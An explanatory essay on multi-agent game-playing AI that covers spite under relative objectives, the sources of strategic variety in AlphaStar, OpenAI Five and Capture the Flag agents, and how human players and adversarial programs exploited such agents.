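Testing whether agents trained on relative objectives become spiteful requires games in which both sides can gain or lose together. The closest experiment is in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024), which trained a language model on its own negotiations over how to divide a set of objects. The two players value the objects differently, so a deal can benefit both, and neither gets anything if they fail to agree.

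Under the experiment's strictly competitive objective, a player's score was its own points minus the other player's. If a deal would give the model 6 points and its partner 8, a model maximising its own points should accept, but one maximising the difference should refuse, because the deal would leave it 2 points behind, whereas without a deal the two would be level. Measured in the game's points, refusing is spite, because the model gives up 6 points to deny its partner 8.

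In preliminary trials, the trained model failed to reach agreement in roughly 95% of its games with people, apparently because it had learned to submit deals the wrong way round. At the end of a negotiation, each player lists the objects it should receive, and the two lists must add up to the full set. The model instead listed what the other player should receive. When two copies did this, their lists still fitted together, so they reached more agreements as training went on. With a person who followed the rules, both lists described the person's share, and the deal failed.

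The researchers attribute this habit to the competitive objective, which left the model with fewer valid agreements to learn from. The model also did poorly when partnered with GPT-4, another language model. The experiment shows that a relative objective can damage cooperation, but the failed deals are not evidence that the model chose to hurt its partners.

*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) looks at adversarial training, in which one agent, the adversary, has the more extreme objective of only minimising another agent's reward. This can be useful in a zero-sum game, where the adversary exposes weaknesses that the other agent can learn to fix. An AlphaStar main exploiter had a similar purpose, and beating a main agent also maximised its own reward.

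In a cooperative game, the two aims conflict. The paper gives a small example in which one of the adversary's actions always leaves the other player with −1. The adversary picks this action because it guarantees the other player the worst result, even though they are supposed to be cooperating. The paper uses the term self-sabotage for an agent acting against its own incentive in the underlying game, and it proposes training methods that look for weaknesses without making agents irrational in this way.

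This example shows what an agent will do if its objective is to cause harm. It doesn't answer the harder question of whether agents would become spiteful if they learned from their own scores but were selected by rank, through a process like the one in Capture the Flag.

A direct test could use repeated choices like A and B. If B lowers the agent's score by $c$ points and its rival's by $h$ points compared with A, an agent with weight $\lambda$ on its rival's score should choose B when $\lambda > c/h$. Researchers could estimate $\lambda$ by varying $c$ and $h$ and recording the agent's choices. An agent that gives up 1 point to take 5 from its rival, but refuses to give up 2 points to take the same 5, has a $\lambda$ between 0.2 and 0.4.

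The researchers would need to train several groups of agents in the same game, some on their own scores and others on score differences. Among the groups trained on their own scores, one would copy the agents with the highest scores and another would copy those that beat their rivals. A higher $\lambda$ in the group that copies agents that beat their rivals would suggest that selection by rank can produce spite even when no agent receives a reward for it.

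The choices would have to come at the end of a game, when weakening the rival could bring no later advantage. Each agent would also need to show that it understood the payoffs, for example by choosing 3 points over 1 when its rival got the same amount either way. This matters because, as the negotiation experiment shows, a confused agent can do as much damage as a spiteful one. The researchers could then continue training all the agents on their own scores alone, without selection by rank, and measure how long any spiteful choices lasted.

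## Where did the variety of strategies come from?

In all three systems, the designers supplied much of the variety. AlphaStar's strategies came largely from human games, OpenAI Five trained under randomised conditions, and the Capture the Flag agents started with random rewards and played on random maps. Competition then influenced which strategies lasted, and AlphaStar's exploiters searched for new ones.

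Variety can mean that the agents in a population play differently from one another, that a single agent plays differently from game to game, or that play changes during training. Averages can hide these differences. Suppose a league has two agents that together build equal numbers of flying and ground units. One agent may always build flying units and the other always ground units, or each may build flying units in half its games and ground units in the rest. The averages are the same in both cases, but a human could prepare much more easily for an agent that always builds flying units than for one that might build either.

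### AlphaStar's human strategies

AlphaStar's policy had the form

$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, z),$$

which is the probability of taking action $a_t$ given everything the agent has observed so far, $s_t$, and a summary of a strategy, $z$. Vinyals and colleagues took each $z$ from a human game. It recorded the player's build order and a summary of the whole game, like the strategies that ROA-Star later gave its exploiters.

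The summary let one network learn many strategies. With a $z$ from a game with early flying units, the network learned to build them early, and with another $z$ it might learn to attack immediately on the ground. During imitation training, the researchers set $z$ to zero 10% of the time, so the network also learned to play without a prescribed strategy. In the league, the main agents sometimes received a $z$ to follow and sometimes chose their own strategy. On Battle.net they always chose their own, so any variety that human opponents saw came from what the agents had learned.

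The penalty for departing from human play worked on individual decisions. It used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If the imitation network takes action $a$ with probability $h(a)$ and the agent takes it with probability $\pi(a)$, one form of the divergence is

$$D(h \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_a h(a) \log\frac{h(a)}{\pi(a)}.$$

Suppose that at a certain point in the game, the imitation network prepares for flying units 10% of the time and otherwise continues with ground units. If the agent lowers this 10% to 1%, the divergence is 0.14. At 0.1% it is 0.37, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. This form of the penalty strongly discourages the agent from giving up an option that humans use. If the two policies swap places in the formula, giving up flying units entirely produces a divergence of only 0.11. Vinyals and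 colleagues name the human-trained policy first when they describe the divergence, which suggests they used the stricter form but doesn't confirm it.

The penalty therefore helped preserve variety within one agent's play. Resets added variety among the league's players by returning exploiters to a network whose play, according to Vinyals and colleagues, differed qualitatively from game to game.

### How much did human data contribute?

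Vinyals and colleagues tested these uses of human data by adding them one at a time. They rated the resulting agents against the same 57 test agents they used in their other ablations.

| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation alone, with no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitation network | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
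| The same, with the strategy summary $z$ | 1,540 |

On this scale, a bot that never acts is rated 0, and the weakest and strongest of the game's built-in bots in the comparison are rated 418 and 603. The agent without human data was still worse than a bot labelled "very easy" after 10 billion steps of training against itself and its past versions, so competition alone had not taught it to play competently.

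Starting from human play was not enough either. Reinforcement learning added only 84 points to imitation when the agent was free to drift away from its starting point, and penalizing that drift added another 380. One explanation is that an unrestrained agent soon abandons many human strategies and is then poorly prepared for varied opponents. But the penalty may also have helped in ways unrelated to variety, such as keeping the agent from losing basic skills while it experimented.

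The last 140 points, from $z$, are similarly ambiguous. Seventeen of the test agents followed fixed, hand-picked values of $z$. An agent trained with many values of $z$ had practised against copies of itself using many human strategies, so it was well prepared for this test. This also helps against human opponents, who use such strategies too. The result shows that the agent could cope with variety, but it doesn't show that the agent's own play was varied.

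The experiment also left out exploiters, so it can't show whether exploiters would have made some of the human data unnecessary, or whether they would have found anything useful without that data.

### What did the agents build?

The most direct evidence about the variety of AlphaStar's strategies is the units its agents built. Vinyals and colleagues tracked the average number of each unit built by the Protoss agents over the 44 days of training. The exploiters moved rapidly through different combinations of units, while the main agents changed theirs more slowly. The researchers take these changes as a sign of diverse strategic progress.

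Competition probably caused part of this. Once the main agents had learned to counter one attack, an exploiter had to find another. But resets would have produced some movement by themselves, because each one returned an exploiter to a human-like mix of units before it specialised again. The averages don't show how much of the movement came from each cause.

The final agents could still play a narrow range of strategies. *TStarBot-X*, the study of a smaller StarCraft II league at Tencent, also examined AlphaStar's published games against humans. In games between two Zerg players, AlphaStar's Zerg agent seemed to build only four kinds of unit (Roaches, Zerglings, Ravagers and Queens), apart from workers and the like. It built a few others against Terran and Protoss. The study suggests that other strategies may be hard to discover in Zerg against Zerg, or unnecessary for good play.

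An agent can be strong without being varied, and the narrow choice of units did not obviously hurt the Zerg agent. In the final evaluation by Vinyals and colleagues, it won five of its six games against Zerg players, compared with 13 of 24 against the other two races. Six games are too few to say much about its true win rate.

A limit on how fast the agents could act may also have encouraged variety. AlphaStar could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, not counting duplicates. In the ablation, the agent rated 1,540 with this limit and 1,536 with the limit halved, but only 1,411 with it doubled and 1,392 with no limit.

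This is surprising, because an agent that is allowed more actions can always choose to take fewer. The higher limit cannot have made the best possible strategy worse, so the loss must have come from what the agent learned. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that it may have spent more effort refining its control of units in battle than learning diverse strategies. The ratings can't confirm this. Counting the strategies that agents used at each limit would be a better test.

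### Copying winners narrows a population

DeepMind said it trained a population of agents for Capture the Flag partly so that each agent would play with diverse teammates and opponents. Each game also used a new random map, so an agent could not succeed by memorising one route to the flag. But all the agents drew from the same supply of maps, so the maps gave them no incentive to play differently from one another.

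Agents differed partly because of their initial rewards, whose sizes could differ by a factor of 100. Copying reduced this variety, because an agent that copied another replaced its own policy and rewards with a version of the other agent's.

This would happen even if the copying were random. Suppose that a population has $N$ agents, and that each copying event replaces one randomly chosen agent with a copy of another. Let $H$ be the chance that two agents picked at random descend from different original agents. The copier and the agent it copied form one of the $N(N-1)/2$ possible pairs, and that pair now has the same ancestor. On average, $H$ therefore becomes

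$$H\left(1 - \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\right).$$

With 30 agents, $H$ starts at 1 and halves after about 300 copies, or ten per agent. After 841 copies on average, or 28 per agent, the whole population descends from a single original. Selection usually speeds this up, because agents copy the winning line. Agents had to wait 1,000 games between exploration steps, which allowed up to 450 copies per agent, but the 70% threshold probably kept the real number much lower.

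Agents with the same ancestor can play differently, since each continues to learn from its own games and copies sometimes start with altered rewards. But the alterations were small. It took thirteen increases of 20% to make a reward ten times as large, and each copy had only a 5% chance of changing it at all. The population could lose a very different set of rewards in one step and then take a long time to produce a similar one. Jaderberg and colleagues list the difficulty of maintaining diversity in the population as one limitation of their method.

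One remedy is to change who plays whom. *Pick Your Battles* (Garnelo, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) advises against training every agent in a population against every other. Czarnecki had worked on both Capture the Flag and AlphaStar. The paper describes matchmaking with an interaction graph, whose links show which agents train against which. Its examples include hierarchies and cycles.

Rock-paper-scissors shows why this might help. Suppose one agent plays rock, one paper and one scissors, and each trains against the other two. The rock agent beats scissors and loses to paper. It would do better by switching to scissors, since it would then beat paper and draw with the other scissors agent, but that would leave no agent playing rock.

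Now suppose paper trains only against rock, rock only against scissors, and scissors only against paper. Each already plays the best reply to its only opponent, so none would gain by changing, and all three strategies survive. AlphaStar's league had some of this structure, because its main exploiters trained only against main agents. In Capture the Flag, any agent could meet any other.

### OpenAI Five varied the games

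OpenAI Five had no population of different agents, so Berner and colleagues instead randomised several conditions in the training games, including which heroes took part and which items they bought. They thought this was necessary because the agent would face many different strategies and situations when playing humans.

The choice of heroes alone produced a great deal of variety. If no hero appears twice in a game, 17 heroes can form

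$$\binom{17}{5} \times \binom{12}{5} = 4{,}900{,}896$$

different pairs of teams, counting the two sides of the map separately. A plan that depends on one hero's abilities fails when that hero is absent. The network therefore had to learn how to play many combinations, although the full game's 117 heroes would have required far more.

Berner and colleagues also randomised the assignment of heroes to lanes, the main paths across the map. They compared training with and without this and found little benefit. They measured only the agent's skill rating, so the comparison does not show whether the agent used a wider range of strategies.

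The researchers also rewarded the network for some randomness in its actions. They added a bonus proportional to the policy's entropy,

$$S(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a) \log \pi(a),$$

which is zero when the agent always chooses the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely. With a smaller bonus than usual, the agent explored too little and learned more slowly. With a larger one, it did much worse because its actions were too random. This kind of variety is shallower than a choice between strategies. An agent might pick unpredictably between two equally good targets while following the same overall plan in every game.

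OpenAI Five's style also changed during training. Early on, it favoured large group fights over collecting resources for later. It could win in under 20 minutes if it gained an early advantage. If it fell behind, it had no way to recover, and the games it lost often took more than 45 minutes. Later it gave more resources to its strongest heroes, as human teams do, and avoided fights when it was behind. The final agent still moved heroes around the map more often than human teams and was more willing to attack with a badly hurt hero.

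These descriptions summarise comments from human players. Berner and colleagues warn that the style is hard to analyse rigorously and was probably influenced by the detailed rewards they designed. Self-play clearly changed the style during the run, but this does not show that the team had several styles available at any one time. A team that avoids fights when behind and seeks them when ahead is adapting within one plan, and it may have no other plan to use against an opponent who has learned that one.

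### A league that lost its variety

*TStarBot-X* provides the clearest test of whether a league produces variety by itself. Its league followed AlphaStar's design and had one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. After imitation training on 309,571 human games, all five played Zerg against Zerg on a single map.

The agents kept improving, but within five days the variety of strategies in the league was "significantly limited". Other units gradually disappeared as almost all the agents came to rely on the same five: Zerglings, Roaches, Banelings, Queens and Ravagers. An earlier version with a different network had run for 20 days and ended up with much the same units, so more time alone did not seem to solve the problem.

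The strategy summary $z$ also lost its effect as reinforcement learning went on. The main agent's opening moved further from the human one it was supposed to follow, and changing $z$ hardly changed its play. In a two-day test, the researchers applied the rewards for following $z$ in every game instead of a quarter of them. The agent then stayed closer to the human openings but improved much more slowly, so they went back to a quarter, accepting less variety within the agent's play in exchange for faster progress.

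To fix this, they first used more human data to train six further versions of the imitation network, each on games that featured a particular unit or strategy, such as Mutalisks, which fly, or an early attack with workers. They then replaced the league exploiters with three new kinds of agent. Every exploiter in the new league trained to beat the main agent, and the table shows what each one started from when a training period began.

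| Type of exploiter | Starting point |
|---|---|
| Main exploiter | The general imitation network |
| Specific exploiter | One of the six specialised networks |
| Evolutionary exploiter | The past evolutionary exploiter with the highest win rate against the main agent |
| Adaptive evolutionary exploiter | A past exploiter of this type that beats the main agent in 20% to 50% of games |

The evolutionary exploiter again uses fitness much as Capture the Flag did, because relative results determine which parameters the next agent inherits. But the parent stays in the league as a frozen opponent, so copying it does not erase another strategy. The researchers still saw copying winners reduce variety when the training periods were too short. Several strong exploiters with similar strategies joined the league in quick succession, and the main agent's estimates of its chances of winning changed sharply.

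The adaptive version counters this by choosing a parent that is good enough to be worth improving but does not yet beat the main agent more often than it loses. It considers only the newest exploiter in each line of descent. If one wins 48% of its games against the main agent and another wins 40%, the next exploiter inherits from the one at 48%. If none qualifies, training restarts from the imitation network. This spreads the search over several lines of descent instead of always extending the strongest.

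The new league produced a much wider range of units and buildings over five days with the same computing power. After 33 days of training it contained 117 agents, and the main agent won more than half of its games against almost all of them. The main agent won every game against a Diamond-ranked player and beat two players of the higher Master rank 5–0 and 4–1, although neither Master player normally played Zerg.

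The main agent also adapted to its opponents. In 100 games against each of three exploiters, it countered Mutalisks with many Hydralisks, which can shoot flying units, and Lurkers, which attack from underground, with more Overseers, which can detect them. Against an early attack with Zerglings and Banelings, it built the same units. But when it played its own copy, it mostly used Roaches, Zerglings and Ravagers. Judged only by its self-play games, it would have looked much less varied than it was, and the same may be true of AlphaStar's Zerg agent.

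The researchers also helped shape these reactions. They had written rules for a few critical situations and trained the agent to imitate them. One rule was to prepare for Hydralisks or flying units after seeing enemy air forces, and another was to make Overseers when the enemy seemed to be planning Lurkers. Two of the three reactions therefore match the researchers' rules. The study reports that without such rules, the agent failed to explore many of the critical strategies during training.

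AlphaStar's league may not have collapsed in the same way. AlphaStar trained on all three races, and the Tencent researchers estimate that its league processed data about 50 times as fast as theirs. They also penalized departures from human play only during the first four minutes of each game, whereas Vinyals and colleagues describe their penalty as continual. Any of these differences could have helped AlphaStar stay more varied.

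Still, the experiment shows that exploiters and past opponents don't guarantee variety. Huang and colleagues' copy of AlphaStar had the same weakness, and both leagues became more varied after their designers added more human strategies.

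## How easily could the finished agents be exploited?

An agent can win nearly all its games and still have an opponent that beats it almost every time. Suppose agent A has 100 possible opponents. It beats 99 of them in 99% of games, but wins only 10% against the last one, which exploits a weakness in its play. Agent B beats each of the 100 in 80% of games. A wins more often than B against a randomly chosen opponent (98% versus 80%), but far less often against the opponent best suited to beat it (10% versus 80%).

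The average also depends on how many opponents know the trick. If a share $q$ of A's opponents learn and use it, A's win rate becomes $0.99 - 0.89q$, which falls below B's once $q$ exceeds about 21%. This matters for an agent that plays in public, because people watch one another's games and copy what works.

Exploitability concerns the worst case, which is the agent's win rate against the strategy that does best against it:

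$$\min_{j}\; \mathbb{P}(\text{agent beats } j).$$

Here $j$ ranges over every strategy an opponent could use. Nobody can try them all in a game like StarCraft II, so testing can only give an upper bound on the agent's worst-case win rate. If one opponent holds the agent to 10%, the worst case is 10% or lower. Even if the agent beats every opponent it faces, the worst case could still be anything. An undefeated record is therefore stronger evidence that the agent is hard to exploit when the opponents knew what they were playing against, met the same agent repeatedly and had time to experiment.

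An exploit lets a player win without being better overall, so an agent that loses to a better player has not necessarily been exploited. The second agent that Berner and colleagues trained beat OpenAI Five in more than 98% of games, probably because it was better at Dota 2.

### Capture the Flag on familiar and unfamiliar maps

Jaderberg and colleagues had two professional game testers look for weaknesses in the FTW agents. When every game used the same map, the testers learned the agents' routes and won consistently after six hours of practice. When the map changed each game, the testers won only 25% of games, drew 6.3% and lost about 69%.

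A player who has learned the agents' routes knows where to wait for a flag carrier and when a base will be empty. On a fixed map, players can add to this knowledge with each game. On a new map most of it is useless, so the testers had to rely on what they had learned about the agents' general habits. Their results dropped sharply, which suggests that most of their advantage was specific to the map.

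The agents had stopped learning, so they played each new game with the same policy and could not adapt to opponents who exploited them. A human team that kept losing its flag in the same corridor would try another route.

The Capture the Flag agents had little reason to become unpredictable during training. Each training game used a new random map, so an opponent had almost no chance to learn an agent's routes and exploit them later. The copying rule counted wins in those games, so an agent with predictable routes could do as well as one that varied them. Training on random maps taught the agents to navigate unfamiliar places, but it didn't reveal a weakness that appears when people play against them on one map for hours.

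Even on changing maps, the testers did better than expected from the ratings Wan gives. By those ratings, two FTW agents should beat two strong human players about 97% of the time. The testers may have been more skilled than the human players who were rated, or their practice may have helped, but one pair of testers is too small a sample to tell.

### AlphaStar's games against anonymous opponents

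In its final test on Battle.net, AlphaStar won 61 of 90 games, or 68%. The table divides the results by race.

| AlphaStar's race | All games won | Against Protoss | Against Terran | Against Zerg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 25 of 30 | 11 of 14 | 4 of 4 | 10 of 12 |
| Terran | 18 of 30 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 7 | 10 of 15 |
| Zerg | 18 of 30 | 8 of 14 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 6 |

The 68% looks low next to OpenAI Five's 99.4%, but Battle.net picks opponents of similar strength. Vinyals and colleagues give the service's formula for the chance that a player rated $r$ beats one rated $r_i$, which is approximately

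$$\Phi\left(\frac{r - r_i}{568}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. By this formula, a player who wins 68% of games is rated about 260 points above the opposition. AlphaStar's three ratings were between 5,835 and 6,275, so most of its opponents were very good players.

AlphaStar did worst as Terran against Protoss and as Zerg against Terran, winning half its games in each matchup. This could easily be chance, since an agent that wins 68% of its games in the long run will win four or fewer out of eight about 23% of the time.

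Vinyals and colleagues designed the test to hide AlphaStar from its opponents. Players could choose whether to take part but were not told which of their games were against AlphaStar. A version from the middle of training lost its anonymity after 50 games, and the researchers stopped its test while its rating was still rising. For the final test they spread the games over several accounts, partly to keep AlphaStar from being identified. They write that these conditions "do not directly measure its susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play".

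Having AlphaStar play anonymously makes sense for measuring its rating, since a rating is supposed to show how an agent does against people playing their normal game. But it also denies players the chance to study one opponent, which the Capture the Flag testers had. Someone who met AlphaStar once and assumed it was human could find a weakness only by accident.

The researchers also chose the number of games to estimate a rating. Blizzard, which makes StarCraft, and professional players advised them that 60 games would be enough to estimate a new professional-level player's rating to within 50 points. A rare counter-strategy can easily go unseen in 60 or even 90 games. If one player in 100 uses a strategy that beats AlphaStar nine times out of ten, there is a 40% chance that none of 90 different opponents will use it. If one does, AlphaStar will probably lose that game, but the totals won't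 distinguish it from the other 28 losses.

The ladder results are some evidence against weaknesses that are easy to stumble upon. Vinyals and colleagues found that AlphaStar's win rate closely matched what the rating formula predicts from the gap between the players' ratings, as it does for human players. If ordinary play often exposed a serious flaw, AlphaStar would have lost to lower-rated players more often than the formula predicts.

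A determined opponent might have had more success. In the blog post *Brief Update on AlphaStar Predictions*, Irpan (2019) describes a rough consensus among people who had followed the games that AlphaStar had clear gaps in its knowledge of StarCraft but made up for them with very good mechanics, meaning precise control of its units. This is a second-hand impression, but it suggests that an opponent could try to create situations where an agent has to understand what is happening and good control isn't enough.

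### How MaNa beat a prototype

MaNa had already beaten a new AlphaStar prototype in a similar way in a January 2019 exhibition game, after losing all five games of his match against AlphaStar the month before. The prototype used a camera view, and DeepMind had trained it for seven days. Its rating on the company's internal scale exceeded 7,000, well above the estimates for both professionals who had played AlphaStar.

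MaNa exploited AlphaStar by flying a small force to the edge of its base in a Warp Prism, a transport aircraft. When AlphaStar turned its army round to defend, he pulled the transport back, and when the army set off again, he returned. He did this several times, building up a stronger army of his own while AlphaStar's marched back and forth. A human professional would probably have left a few units at home or built something that could shoot the transport down.

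This was one game against an unfinished agent, so it is weak evidence of how the final AlphaStar would have handled the same trick. But it does show that an agent's worst-case performance can be much worse than its rating suggests. The prototype's rating came mostly from games against other agents, and a reaction that had worked well enough against them became a serious weakness once a person noticed it and kept provoking it.

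DeepMind's post about the match, which also mentions this defeat, says league training finds the approaches that are "most reliable and least likely to go wrong". That claim is justified only for opponents in the league, which did not include MaNa.

### Strategies held out from training

Vinyals and colleagues also tested the main agents against the 17 agents from their ablations that used hand-picked strategies, such as an early attack with Photon Cannons, which are normally defensive buildings. They trained these validation agents without exploiters and kept them out of the league's training.

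The graph's vertical axis label is inconsistent with its caption. The axis is labelled as the percentage of validation strategies beaten, and the curves rise during training. The caption describes the curves as the proportion of validation agents that beat the main agents in more than 80 of 160 games. By that definition, a rising curve would mean the main agents were getting worse. The paper's text says they did better against the validation agents over time, so the axis label is probably correct and the caption has the two sides reversed.

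Even on that reading, the measure is coarse, because a main agent that wins 81 of 160 games against a strategy gets the same credit as one that wins all 160. An agent could therefore score 100% while losing almost half its games against each strategy on the list.

The strategies may not have been very new to the main agents either. The agents had practised many human strategies in training, so they could have met similar openings many times.

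Each validation agent followed a plan fixed in advance and did not look for the main agents' weaknesses. Good results against these agents show that AlphaStar could cope with a range of known strategies, which is useful against people on a ladder. Measuring exploitability would require opponents that could change their plans after seeing how AlphaStar responded.

### OpenAI Five in professional matches

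Before OpenAI Five beat OG, an earlier version lost two games at The International, the Dota 2 world championship, in August 2018, one to a professional team and the other to a group of Chinese star players. The Wire, an Indian news site, noted that the program's five heroes seemed to avoid splitting up. Heroes take a long time to cross the large map, so a team that stays together leaves much of it undefended.

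OpenAI continued training for another eight months. OpenAI (2019) reports that the version that played OG beat the 2018 version in 99.9% of games, though the comparison used the newer edition of Dota 2, which the older agent had not trained on. This shows a big improvement in playing strength, but not whether the agent had lost its old weakness, because the 2018 version had the same habits and was unlikely to exploit them.

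OG then lost both their games, each in less than 40 minutes. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, they had tried to exploit the bots' weaknesses. But two games give even a very good team little time to find any, and such a short match is weak evidence of small differences in strength. If the teams had been equal, OpenAI Five would still have had a one in four chance of winning both games.

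Berner and colleagues similarly write that the win indicated a very high level of skill but did not prove that the agent could handle the variety of challenges the human community could present. To test that, they opened the agent to the public for four days in an event called OpenAI Five Arena.

### Could the public find a way to win?

The Arena was the only one of these tests in which large numbers of people knowingly tried to beat one of the three systems. OpenAI wanted to learn how exploitable OpenAI Five was and whether anyone could beat it reliably. OpenAI's earlier one-on-one bot had been vulnerable to clever strategies. Irpan (2019), writing the day after the OG match, fully expected somebody to find a "cheese" strategy, a risky trick that works because the opponent doesn't know how to answer it.

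WIN.gg reports that OpenAI had also switched off the agent's learning for the event, so a strategy that worked on Thursday would still work on Sunday. In this respect, the Arena resembled the fixed-map test in Capture the Flag.

Most teams had little practice against OpenAI Five. Berner and colleagues count 3,193 teams in 7,257 games, an average of 2.3 games per team, or 1.3 excluding abandoned games. GamesBeat, a games news site, reports that one person played for nearly 30 hours, but few teams can have studied the agent as closely as the Capture the Flag testers studied theirs. The 99.4% win rate mostly shows how OpenAI Five did against teams playing it for the first or second time.

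Only 29 teams beat OpenAI Five, winning 42 games between them. One team won ten of those games. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) says three other teams won three games in a row, but WIN.gg mentions only two teams with streaks of three or more.

Engadget reports that one team won ten games and three others won three each, which does not fit the paper's total of 42 wins by 29 teams. Those four teams would have 19 wins between them, leaving 23 for the other 25 teams, each of which must have won at least once. The sources may have counted teams differently. GamesBeat reports 115 winning players, fewer than the 145 in 29 separate teams of five, so some people probably won with more than one line-up.

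The most important result for exploitability is the one team's ten wins. ONE Esports, an esports news site, reports that the team won them in a row and consistently used split-pushing, in which players attack different parts of the map at once and avoid one big fight with the enemy team. Luck is unlikely to explain the streak, because a team with a 50% chance of winning each game would win ten in a row only about once in 1,000 attempts. A team would need about a 93% chance in each game to have an even chance of such a streak. OpenAI Five was probably losing to this team most of the time.

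Split-pushing also fits what people had noticed about OpenAI Five's style. In 2018 its heroes seemed reluctant to separate, and Berner and colleagues write that it still relied heavily on large group battles after it had improved. A team that spreads out gives it no group to fight, so it must either keep its five heroes together and lose buildings elsewhere or divide them and play in a way it practised less. This explanation is an inference from descriptions of its play, and confirming it would require the replays of the ten games.

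Self-play could easily leave such a gap. The opponent in 80% of training games was the same network, which also tended to fight in groups, and the past versions in the other 20% had learned in the same way. Randomly chosen heroes and items varied the situations, but training did not reward an opponent for refusing to fight just because the current agent handled that badly.

PCGamesInsider.biz's *Over 99 per cent of players couldn’t beat OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot* reports that Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, said the event had revealed no exploits that were easy to carry out. The results support him. The Arena had a public leaderboard, and 486,000 people watched its games online, according to GamesBeat. If ordinary teams could have copied the split-pushing strategy, many probably would have by the last day, and OpenAI Five would have lost far more than 42 games.

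The winners were strong players, with an average rating of 6,500. OpenAI puts the 95th percentile at about 5,000. They didn't all win in the same way. The first team to win, the Thai professionals Alpha Red, killed 34 heroes and lost 24 in a 45-minute game, which sounds more like a straightforward battle than an attempt to avoid one.

Some of the weakness may have come from the program's scripted components, which Brockman pointed to, according to ONE Esports. Hand-written rules decided matters such as the order in which heroes bought items. More training games could teach the network to work around a bad rule, but they could not change the rule.

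### Attackers trained to beat one program

According to GamesBeat, people played for a total of 10.7 years in the Arena, about as much as OpenAI Five generated in 12 minutes of training. A learning program can search for weaknesses by playing far more games than people can, and researchers have used this approach in Go.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, a Go program that had learned mainly by playing itself and was stronger than any human. They froze KataGo and trained a second program solely to beat it. This attacker could use KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. After training, it won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

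The attacker was weak enough at Go that human amateurs could beat it easily. It won by luring KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo did not recognise the danger until it was too late to save the stones. A human expert learned the method and used it to beat strong Go programs without computer help.

KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo, which makes this another rock-paper-scissors cycle. A tournament between strong players would never reveal the cycle, because none of them would have a reason to play like the attacker.

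The obvious remedy is to train the program against the attack. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested a version of KataGo trained on hand-made positions containing the trap, another trained against a series of new attackers, and a Go program with a different type of neural network. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but none stopped a new attacker trained against the defended program. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring.

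The Go results matter most for OpenAI Five and the Capture the Flag agents, which had no exploiters. Like KataGo, they learned from opponents that were trying to play well, or to collect rewards that usually went with playing well. A weakness that only a strange and otherwise poor strategy would expose could survive any amount of this training. In Capture the Flag, selection would have worked against an agent that specialised in such a strategy, as it did against the specialist in the earlier ten-agent example.

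In Go, both players see the whole board, and an attacker can steer the game towards a prepared position. Setting such a precise trap may be harder in Dota 2 and Capture the Flag, which hide information and have several players acting at once. But these games also allow many more kinds of behaviour, so an attacker has more strategies to try. The success against KataGo makes similar weaknesses plausible in OpenAI Five and FTW, but finding out how serious they are would require training attackers against those agents.

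### Would AlphaStar's exploiters have found such attacks?

Like the attacker in Go, AlphaStar's main exploiters only had to beat one kind of opponent. They might have discovered the sort of trick MaNa played with the transport, since it uses ordinary units and exploits an obvious overreaction.

The exploiters would have been less likely to find a strategy as odd as the ring in Go. Each one started from the network trained on human games, and the penalty for departing from human play presumably applied to exploiters too. That penalty would have discouraged strategies that no sensible human would play, which are the kind that worked against KataGo.

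A main exploiter also had at most about 22 hours to train before its reset, and its targets kept changing during that time, whereas the attackers in Go had a fixed target. These limits are another reason why the main exploiters' decline does not prove that the main agents had few weaknesses left.

The closest parallel to AlphaStar's league is the version of KataGo that trained against a series of new attackers, learning from each one before facing the next. It became better at stopping the attacks it had seen, but a new attacker still beat it. AlphaStar's main agents had some advantages, because they trained against several types of exploiter at once and kept facing old exploiters that could still beat them. Whether this made them harder to exploit than KataGo is uncertain, because a ladder test against opponents who didn't know they were playing AlphaStar could not have shown the difference.
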